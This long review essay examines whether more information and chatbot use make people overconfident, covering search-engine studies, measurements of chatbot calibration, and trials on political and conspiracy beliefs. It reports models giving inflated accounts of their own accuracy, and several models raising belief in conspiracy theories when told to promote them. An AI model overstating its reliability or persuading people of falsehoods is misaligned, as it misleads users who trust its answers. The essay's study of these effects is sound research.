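More information sometimes reduces overconfidence. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people for ranges that should contain the true value of a quantity 90% of the time. The ranges were too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence. But when people had more information, they gave wider ranges and predicted more accurately, so they were less overconfident.

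*The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) found that people who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking tended to collect more information before making an estimate, and that those who collected more performed better. This finding is about performance, though, and people who choose to look further may differ in other ways from those who stop early.

### Why more facts feel like better evidence

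Tsai and colleagues suggest that people grow more confident as they get more information because they don't allow for their limited ability to combine it. Thirty statistics contain more useful information than six, so someone who could combine them all correctly would be right to be more confident, but most people can't do that.

Research on how experts reach their judgments supports this idea. The CIA chapter describes an experiment in which stock analysts predicted the long-term growth of 50 securities, then said how much weight they had given each factor. A statistical model fitted to their predictions was a more accurate description of their method than their own accounts. Experts in such studies typically believe they use many factors, but a few account for most of their judgments. One suggested reason is that they remember having considered each factor at some point and don't notice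 that they rarely consider more than one or two at once. A handicapper with 40 facts may feel that all of them support the ranking, even if only five determined it.

More facts also give people more to choose from. The psychologist Art Markman points out in The Health Care Blog article that performance statistics don't all point to the same conclusion, so someone with a favourite can pick out those that support it. Picking statistics this way would raise confidence even if every statistic were accurate and relevant.

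The most influential general account is Griffin and Tversky's *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). It distinguishes the *strength* of evidence (how extreme it is) from its *weight* (how reliable it is). In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the credibility of the writer is weight. Griffin and Tversky argue that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight. Their account therefore predicts overconfidence when evidence is striking but unreliable, and underconfidence when it is reliable but unremarkable.

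Suppose someone knows that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time but has no idea which side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Three heads in three tosses make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads. Nineteen heads in 33 tosses, a surplus of five, make it 88% likely. The longer series is better evidence, but only 58% of its tosses are heads, so a person who goes by the proportion will find three out of three more convincing.

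People made this kind of mistake in the experiments described in *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force office that funded the work. They overestimated the probability of a hypothesis when a small sample gave a lopsided result and underestimated it when a large sample gave a more even one. In a further study, people predicted whether they, and someone they had met briefly, would choose to cooperate in a series of games. They were clearly overconfident about the other person, of whom they had only a limited but vivid impression, and slightly underconfident about themselves.

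This theory doesn't fit the handicappers neatly. If people neglect the amount of evidence, more evidence should raise their confidence too little, not too much. The theory can explain Slovic's result only if the extra facts made the evidence look stronger without making it more reliable. That is plausible for Oskamp's case file, because each new chapter of a life story makes the person more vivid. It is less obvious for a table of racing statistics, where people's limited ability to use many facts at once may be a better explanation.

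Peterson and Pitz's result looks like an exception to the other studies. Their participants made more extreme estimates, and showed more certainty, when they had less information. Griffin and Tversky's account makes this easier to explain, since they would expect it of people who form a strong impression from little evidence.

### Searching and knowing

All of these experiments measured people's confidence in a particular prediction, but the best-known work on search engines measured what people thought they could explain on their own.

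In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand zippers and other everyday devices. Participants rated their understanding of a device, wrote out step by step how it works, and then lowered their rating. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People recognise a zipper and know what it does, and they mistake this for knowing how its parts work together. Because they seldom have to explain how it works, they rarely discover the mistake.

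Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) tested whether searching the internet inflates ratings of this kind. They drew on the idea of *transactive memory*, the way couples and teams share the work of remembering. One partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of bills, and each needs to know only whom to ask. The internet can fill the same role for almost any subject. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Fisher contrasts it with phoning a friend who is good at trivia or leafing through an encyclopaedia. Google often completes the question and displays an answer without a click, so little reminds people that the knowledge came from somewhere else.

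The team ran nine experiments. In the basic version, some people searched online for explanations and then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics. They rated themselves higher than people who hadn't searched. Looking up how a zipper works can't teach anyone about the weather, so their higher ratings couldn't reflect anything they had learned from searching.

The effect might have arisen because the people without a search engine spent less time on the task, read worse explanations, or lost confidence after struggling to answer. But according to the paper's abstract, quoted on the blog Information Literacy (2015), the effect remained when the researchers controlled for time, content and freedom to choose what to search for, and it appeared even when the search found nothing useful.

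Participants might also have misread the question and rated how well they could explain things with the internet's help. So the researchers asked how active people expected their brains to be while answering, which is harder to misread that way. Those who had searched online expected more activity than those who hadn't. Another experiment indicated that searching hadn't made people more confident about everything.

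*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated and extended the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Because both groups read the same explanations, something about the search itself must contribute to the difference.

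The searchers may have rated themselves higher because the explanations felt familiar, rather than because they confused the internet with their own memory. A results page previews the text of the pages it lists, and people easily mistake familiarity for understanding. The difference in ratings also doesn't show whether the searchers rated themselves too highly or the readers rated themselves too low. Only a test of what both groups could explain would show that.

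Ward's 2021 paper, *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own*, includes a more direct test of whether people confuse their sources. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment in which people answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia. They then saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones, and had to say whether they had answered from their own knowledge or with the internet. The Google users made more mistakes about the source, and were more likely to credit their own memory with something they had found online.

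Both groups had used the internet, so internet access alone can't explain the result. Ward attributes it to how seamless Google is. Finding a fact inside a Wikipedia article takes more work, which probably leaves people with a memory of having looked it up.

*Harder Than You Think* supports this reading. Its 2,440 participants, recruited online, were better calibrated when help was delayed or when they had to actively choose to get it. The tasks included recalling general knowledge and past events. If quick, automatic help makes people overconfident on such different tasks, the internet may have this effect mainly because it is so fast, and we may not need to assume that people treat it as a partner in remembering.

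### The replication problem

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) is one of the most famous papers in this field, but its evidence is the weakest. It introduced what became known as the Google effect, in which "we forget something because we know we can Google it later" (McGill, *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated*). Wegner had originated the theory of transactive memory, and the paper treated the internet as a new form of it.

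One of its experiments used a colour-naming task, in which people name the colour a word appears in and are slower when the word's meaning distracts them. Sparrow and colleagues found that after a set of hard trivia questions, people were slower to name the colours of computer-related words than of general ones. This suggested that people who don't know an answer immediately start thinking about computers.

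Camerer and colleagues tried to repeat this experiment in 2018 as part of a large project on social science findings from *Nature* and *Science*. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the attempt as a failure. The difference was in the expected direction, but if there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 26% of the time in the first round of data, and about 45% of the time after the team added a second round.

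*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* points out that the first replication team had trouble reproducing the procedure because the original researchers hadn't supplied their materials. This later attempt also found no convincing evidence of the effect. Shaw (2022), in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*, reports another unsuccessful replication.

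These failures weaken the idea that people think of the internet whenever they are stuck. They don't bear directly on overconfidence, which the colour-naming experiment didn't measure. The finding that searching raises people's ratings of their own knowledge is better supported, thanks to work by Eliseev and Marsh.

### From a page of results to one answer

Horse races are hard to predict however much one knows, so the handicappers soon reached the limit of their accuracy, and any further confidence was unjustified. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question, by contrast, may become far more accurate, and would then be right to feel much more confident. The older studies give good reason to suspect that confidence will rise, but how much of the rise is excessive depends on how good the chatbot's answers are.

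The handicappers also had to combine the facts themselves, whereas a chatbot does most of that for its user. Tsai and colleagues' explanation, that people overrate their ability to use a lot of information, therefore applies better to someone with twenty browser tabs open than to someone reading a single reply. Griffin and Tversky's account applies more easily to chatbots. A complete, decisive answer looks like strong evidence, but its weight depends on how often the chatbot is right about that kind of question, which the user can't tell from the answer.

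People rarely look for reasons against their own answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people choose an answer and then write down a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only listing contradicting reasons made their confidence better match their accuracy. A page of search results can supply such reasons without the reader having to think of them, because it can show disagreement that a chatbot's single answer would hide.

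But the dissenting page only helps people who read it, and Markman's point about football statistics applies to search results too. Someone with ten links can open just the three that agree with them, and may end up surer than someone who read one balanced chatbot reply. Either tool could leave people better calibrated, and researchers have since compared the two directly.

If delay and active choice protect people from overconfidence, as the work on outside help suggests, an AI summary that appears unasked above search results should inflate confidence more than the same text from a chatbot the user chose to open. A chatbot also replies like another person, so users may find it easier to remember that it gave them the answer than to remember which of several web pages did. Repeating Ward's source test with a chatbot alongside Google and Wikipedia could show whether this is enough to offset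 any overconfidence caused by the chatbot's fast replies.

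## Measurements of models: how sure chatbots sound and how readers take it

A chatbot could make its users overconfident if its answers sound more certain than their accuracy warrants and readers take that certainty at face value.

Researchers measure a model's confidence either by reading the probability it assigns to its answer or by asking it to state its confidence as a number. Users usually see only the answer's tone, which may be just as confident when the probability is low.

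### Stated confidence

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions on general knowledge, science, logic and reading, and to rate their confidence in each answer. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were right, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

That average combines too much confidence on hard questions with too little on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect and that people show too. The models were too sure of their answers to logic problems from the US law school admission test, and got only 59% of them right. On easier science and reading questions, most of the models weren't sure enough. To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the team also had the models guess the age at which someone would die, given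 the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models then stated how likely their guess was to fall within a set number of years of the truth, and the team used US life tables to find the true chance. With a margin of one year, the models were 34% sure and the true chance was under 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 81% sure and the true chance was 92%.

The 9 points therefore depend partly on which questions were asked. If a model's confidence changes less than its accuracy does as questions get harder or easier, the model will look overconfident on a hard enough test and underconfident on an easy enough one.

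Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the lifespan questions, their confidence averaged 53.5% and their accuracy 54.2%, so they weren't overconfident overall. The ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy.

Older models did worse. Sun and colleagues tested five of them on 10,000 yes-or-no questions, which a program generated from linked facts so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. GPT-3.5 was 94% sure and right 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. OpenAI's later model o1 was right 73% of the time but about as sure, at 95%. People who answered a sample of the questions were 70% sure and right 66% of the time.

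People and models were about equally overconfident when they were completely sure, with people right 81% of the time and GPT-4o about 80%. By the fitted trend, when stated confidence fell to 90%, people's accuracy fell by only about five points, while GPT-4o's fell to about 54%, far below the confidence it stated.

In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast, the psychologists Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer discuss experiments they published with colleagues in 2025. People and chatbots predicted how many questions they would get right, answered them, and then estimated their score without seeing the results. People tended to lower their estimates after doing badly. But in a version of Pictionary, Gemini predicted it would identify about 12 of 20 drawings, identified about one, and then estimated its score at about 16. Oppenheimer suggests that people notice when a task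 feels hard and that the models lack this cue.

Overall, though, Cash and Oppenheimer found that chatbots were about as overconfident as people, and that their confidence was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude was sometimes underconfident. The inability to learn from a bad performance was most obvious in one model on one task. All the models they tested are now old.

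### Newer models

The best recent models can match a person on a test of confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could be expected to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

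Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newest tested. People who use a company's free or fast model may therefore get much worse estimates than they would from its best model.

The tie between the volunteer and the best models is also a little misleading, because the Brier score depends on both accuracy and how well one judges one's own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated a single, perfectly calibrated confidence throughout, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying their confidence from answer to answer cut the volunteer's score in half and Gemini's by a little over a quarter. So the volunteer knew less but had a better idea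 of which answers to trust, though one volunteer can't represent people in general.

Even a recent, powerful model can be far too confident on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's estimated chance of success averaged 62%, but it settled nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating 50% every time.

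Its ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUC of 0.71. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many it would settle.

The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. A list of the problems that look most solvable will include many that are overrated, and the study leaves out every conjecture the model rated below 50%. The model was also predicting whether it would find a proof, not rating its confidence in an answer it had already given.

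### Answering or declining

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test of difficult factual questions. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. At launch, the best models scored barely above zero. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

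Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a lower score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Leaving partial answers aside, about 76% of Claude's answers were right, compared with 93% of Gemini's, so someone who believed every answer would form more false beliefs with Claude, even though it answered more questions correctly.

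The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. This rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a model can lower it by declining to answer almost every question. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. GPT-6 Astra led that edition's overall ranking with a score of 44.

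Wrong answers don't prove overconfidence either. Under this scoring rule, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, so even a perfectly calibrated one would give many wrong answers. Users need wording that lets them tell an answer the model is 55% sure of from one it is 95% sure of.

### Why training can produce assured answers

A model that has only learned to predict the next word usually produces fairly well-calibrated probabilities. Its calibration gets worse when developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

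*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after the later training. It used the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The later training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and calibration error by another 2.7. These changes in the models parallel the claim that LLM use may make people better informed but less well calibrated.

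One likely cause is how developers grade answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training for a high score teaches the model to guess. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues for the point that training favours an answer, even an incorrect one, over "I don't know".

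People's preferences may be another cause. Many developers have people compare pairs of answers, train a second program to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Leng and colleagues, as summarised by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that these scoring programs tend to favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Steyvers and colleagues add that people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so this training may make answers more convincing than they should be.

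Steyvers and colleagues also suggest a cause unrelated to human preferences. A model writes one word at a time, and each word has to fit those before it. Once it has written "The answer is B", the most likely continuation is an argument for B. This conjecture would explain how a model can assign B a probability of 50% and still argue for it without expressing doubt.

In an experiment that fits this idea, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the team measured confidence. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy would have made the models more confident in the user's answer instead.

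In the main experiment, the team presented each question's four options in turn as the model's own answer. Three of every four of these answers were wrong, and the model might never have chosen them, so the result is a less direct measure of how models judge the answers they really give. But the difference remained, at 8 to 20 points, when the team used the same questions without options.

So asking a chatbot whether it is sure of what it has just written may be a poor check. Oppenheimer describes telling one to double-check its information about how to submit a paper. The chatbot replied that it had, but the information was still wrong. The experiment suggests that users would get a more cautious estimate by pasting the answer into a new conversation and presenting it as their own.

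Asking a model for its confidence before it answers may also help. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had models estimate, without answering, how many of ten questions they could get right. On expert-level physics questions, this cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 43 points to 21. When the team told the models to answer as an expert or as a layman, the models' stated confidence changed to match the role but their accuracy stayed much the same, which is a reason to be wary of any confidence figure a chatbot offers.

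### What readers make of the answers

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether readers can tell from a model's prose how likely its answer is to be right. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o on short-answer trivia questions.

For a multiple-choice question, the team took the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as its next word, and scaled them to add up to 100%. The letter with the highest probability was the model's answer, and that probability was its confidence. For a trivia question, they had the model give an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

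The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the model was right. Each person judged 40 questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style.

For all three models, readers' estimates were much further from the truth than the models' own probabilities, a difference called the calibration gap. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was about 29 points. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from people who were very sure of answers that were often wrong. Readers who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated than the rest.

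Readers also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, which Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. The table gives the AUC.

| | Model's probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

If one answer were right and another wrong, the model's probability would be higher for the right one about three times in four. Readers would pick out the right one about six times in ten, not much better than chance.

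The choice of questions may explain part of the calibration gap. The team deliberately included many questions the model was unsure about, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. A reader who expected the model to do as well as it does on more typical questions would have overrated it. Such overrating can't explain the discrimination gap, because overrating every answer by the same amount doesn't change the AUC.

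The readers mostly lacked the expertise to judge the answers for themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The model's probabilities contained the useful information, but its written answers conveyed very little of it.

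These models are old, and newer ones are right more often, so the same level of trust might be justified today. But the discrimination gap wouldn't necessarily shrink, because a model can become more accurate and still sound equally sure of every answer.

### Longer explanations and plainer doubts

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the team varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

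Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at judging whether it was. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between them.

People overestimating the AI's accuracy can't fully explain this, because the bare answers came from the same model. The text itself must have made people somewhat more confident. The experiment doesn't show whether they took length as a sign of quality or felt they had understood the reasoning.

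People were least confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". The team had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's probability. To see what would happen if the wording matched it, they kept only the ratings in which "I am not sure" had accompanied a low probability, "I am somewhat sure" a medium one, and "I am sure" a high one.

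In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. Both gaps narrowed, though readers' calibration generally remained worse than the model's.

However, the improvement comes from a simulation, and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose expressions of uncertainty were consistently informative. People might learn to rely on such a chatbot more than these readers did, or tire of its hedging and ignore it. The team also chose the boundaries between low, medium and high probability to suit the same data, but reports that the exact boundaries made little difference.

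Matching the wording to the probability didn't make people's own answers more accurate. A reader who learns that the model is probably wrong about a physics question still doesn't know the right answer. Outside the laboratory they could look it up, and most of the benefit of an accurate "I am not sure" presumably comes from readers doing so.

### Trust in the model and confidence in oneself

Participants in these experiments rated the model. Someone can be 90% sure that GPT-3.5 is right about a collision between two carts while aware that they know no physics. Their mistake about the model needn't change their opinion of their own knowledge.

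At the end of the session, Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate how well they would do on similar questions in each topic. For the multiple-choice topics, the median estimates ranged from 30% to 45%. In earlier research, online workers without specialist knowledge had scored 35% on similar questions. So participants who had just overrated the model's knowledge don't seem to have greatly overrated their own. But the researchers didn't collect estimates before the session or include a group without AI, so we can't tell whether reading the explanations changed how participants rated their own knowledge.

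Trust in the model more directly affects how sure people are of the answers they give with its help. Someone who adopts the model's answer, as most of these participants did, will probably be about as sure of their own answer as they are of the model's. That would make them overconfident in their assisted answers, as the theory of an overrated adviser predicts. Testing whether they were more overconfident than they would have been alone would take an experiment with a no-AI group, such as the one Sun and colleagues ran separately.

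## Tests of knowledge: what people know after using a chatbot

A chatbot might make people better informed while they are using it, just afterward, or months later. How much they gain also depends on what they would have used instead, which for most people is a search engine or a textbook.

### Decisions with the chatbot open

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants had to compare two SUVs and pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

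People with the GPT-3.5 tool finished faster and were more satisfied than people with the search engine. When the tool's facts were right, both groups chose about as accurately, so the tool saved people time without leaving them better informed. The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in everyone's last task because the model tended to give the car's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down, which made the 4Runner look smaller than the other car when it was actually roomier. Participants relied too much on the wrong figure.

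The experiment dates from spring 2023, and a current chatbot that looks up the manufacturer's specifications would probably get the 4Runner right. But an Oxford-led medical trial found that accurate facts in the model aren't always enough. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked.

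Tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than people without an LLM.

Participants therefore didn't benefit from most of the models' knowledge. They often left out important symptoms or failed to recognise the right suggestion among several. Newer models might do better by asking about symptoms the user leaves out. But their higher scores on medical exams can't show this, because the models in the trial already did well on their own.

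### Political facts, minutes later

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested what people believed just after they researched a political topic. Its study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), began with a survey of 2,499 people in the days after the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had recently used one to find out about politics or current affairs.

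In the main trial, 1,147 other UK residents rated 16 statements on a seven-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". The statements, half of them true and half false, covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again. The two topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

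Research moved people's beliefs towards the truth, but the shifts were small. On a seven-point scale, chatbot users' agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and their agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. The corresponding changes among search engine users were 0.08 and 0.10. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on the research, compared with 20 for search engine users.

The UK AI Security Institute says that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". That is right compared with not researching the topic at all, but the evidence that chatbots are as good as search is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the team's statistical model, researching a topic had an effect of 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The team had decided beforehand to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible,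 and it cites the interval's coverage of this whole range as support for equality. But the usual test requires the interval to fit inside the range, and this one extends beyond both ends. Given this interval, chatbots could be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

The trial didn't measure confidence separately from belief. Someone who moves from 5 to 6 on a true statement may have learned something or may just feel more confident, and there is no set share of statements that a person who answers "6" should get right. Average ratings can also hide a few people who became certain of something false. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) treats political knowledge and confidence in one's understanding as separate outcomes, but it examines which features of a chatbot's replies are associated with changes in each, not whether confidence grows faster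 than knowledge.

Averages are a particular problem in the team's follow-up experiments, which had 1,711 participants. Some used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support whatever the user already believed, or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Luettgau and colleagues found that these people's beliefs changed no differently from those of people using the ordinary version. But a chatbot that reinforces everyone's opinion would raise believers' ratings and lower doubters', and these changes could cancel out in the average. The same could happen with a chatbot that argues for a random side. The team checked whether people had switched sides on political issues, but that check would miss anyone who became surer of their existing opinion. The experiments therefore can't rule out that the supportive chatbot made people overconfident.

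### Conspiracy theories and unwarranted confidence

Experiments on conspiracy theories measure confidence directly and show that it falls. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The participant then talked to the model for about eight minutes. The model tried to refute the specific evidence given by a randomly chosen majority of participants, and discussed a neutral topic with the rest.

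When the model argued against people's theory, their belief in it fell by about 20% on average. In the first of two experiments, as originally published, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. Just over 27% of the group the model argued with ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The group's belief hadn't recovered ten days or two months later.

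The paper's data contained mistakes, and *Science*, the journal that published it, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

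The effect also appears with a newer model. In an experiment with 903 people and GPT-5.2, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026, *Just the Facts*) found that average belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked about an unrelated topic. A single tailored message, with no conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points.

In another experiment, the same researchers used GPT-4 and removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The effect did not detectably change when they told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, when it wrote half as much, or when participants knew it was meant to change their minds. But when the researchers told the model not to use facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard conversation.

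The effect also does not seem to depend on people deferring to a machine. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the effect appeared whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI. The conversations also reduce confidence in politically charged beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed the 2020 US election was fraudulent. An AI that addressed their specific claims reduced their confidence in that belief more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong did.

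These results bear on calibration because participants rated how sure they were that a statement was true. If the statement is false, someone who is 80% sure of it is overconfident by 80 points, and lowering their confidence makes them more accurate and better calibrated. Most of the theories were probably false. In related experiments, a fact-checking program classified 91% of participants' theories as false and 2% as true.

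In the standard GPT-4 conversation, average confidence fell from 80.5% to 69.6%, and people's ratings became more spread out. By a rough calculation that assumes every theory was false, the average Brier score improved from 0.67 to 0.54. Answering 50% for every theory would have scored 0.25, so most participants were still far too sure. But the conversation reduced their overconfidence as it improved their beliefs, which is the opposite of what the claim about chatbots implies.

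The choice of participants partly explains this. The researchers included only people who were at least 50% sure of a theory, so the chatbot had plenty of unwarranted confidence to remove and little chance to add any. It has more room to add some when an ordinary user asks about something they have no opinion on.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people closer to that position, who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. People who heard the case in favour also rated the arguments as stronger and more informative. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised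 belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote the theory. GPT-5.2 usually refused and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points.

The participants in these experiments were evidently poor at telling sound arguments from invented ones. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only true claims, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points, and its arguments against one still lowered belief by 11 points. A chatbot that makes only true claims can therefore make people better informed even if they can't check what it tells them, but they are equally vulnerable to a chatbot that makes false claims.

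One experiment suggests that such conversations may also improve people's judgment about things they never discussed with the chatbot. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, people with conspiratorial views about an assassination attempt on Donald Trump became less convinced if they discussed it with an LLM than if they read a fact sheet or chatted about something else. Two months later, after a second attempt, those who had discussed the first with an LLM were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new one. Based on the wording of the conversations, the paper attributes this to the model's encouragement of caution as well as its facts. *Just the Facts* has better evidence that facts matter, because the effect shrank when its researchers removed them. But facts about the first attempt could hardly have refuted theories about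 the second, so people may also have learned some caution.

### Learning from ready-made answers

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that people learn less deeply from an LLM's summary than from web search, even when both contain the same core facts. Finding sources and fitting them together helps searchers understand the topic, and an LLM does that work for its users.

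The paper covers seven experiments with 10,462 people. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes the basic design for a general audience. Participants learned about a topic with either ChatGPT or Google, using the tool for as long as they liked, and then wrote advice for someone else. The ChatGPT users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter and more generic and contained fewer facts. In one experiment, 1,501 other people read the advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), these readers found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

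Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that Melumad and Yun tried adding links to the chatbot's answers in a study of about 800 people, but only about one in four clicked on any link.

Writing advice isn't a direct test of knowledge, because someone who knows a lot but doesn't feel like writing will also produce a short, generic answer. The ChatGPT users did make less effort. A quiz on the same material would show how much of the difference came from what people knew.

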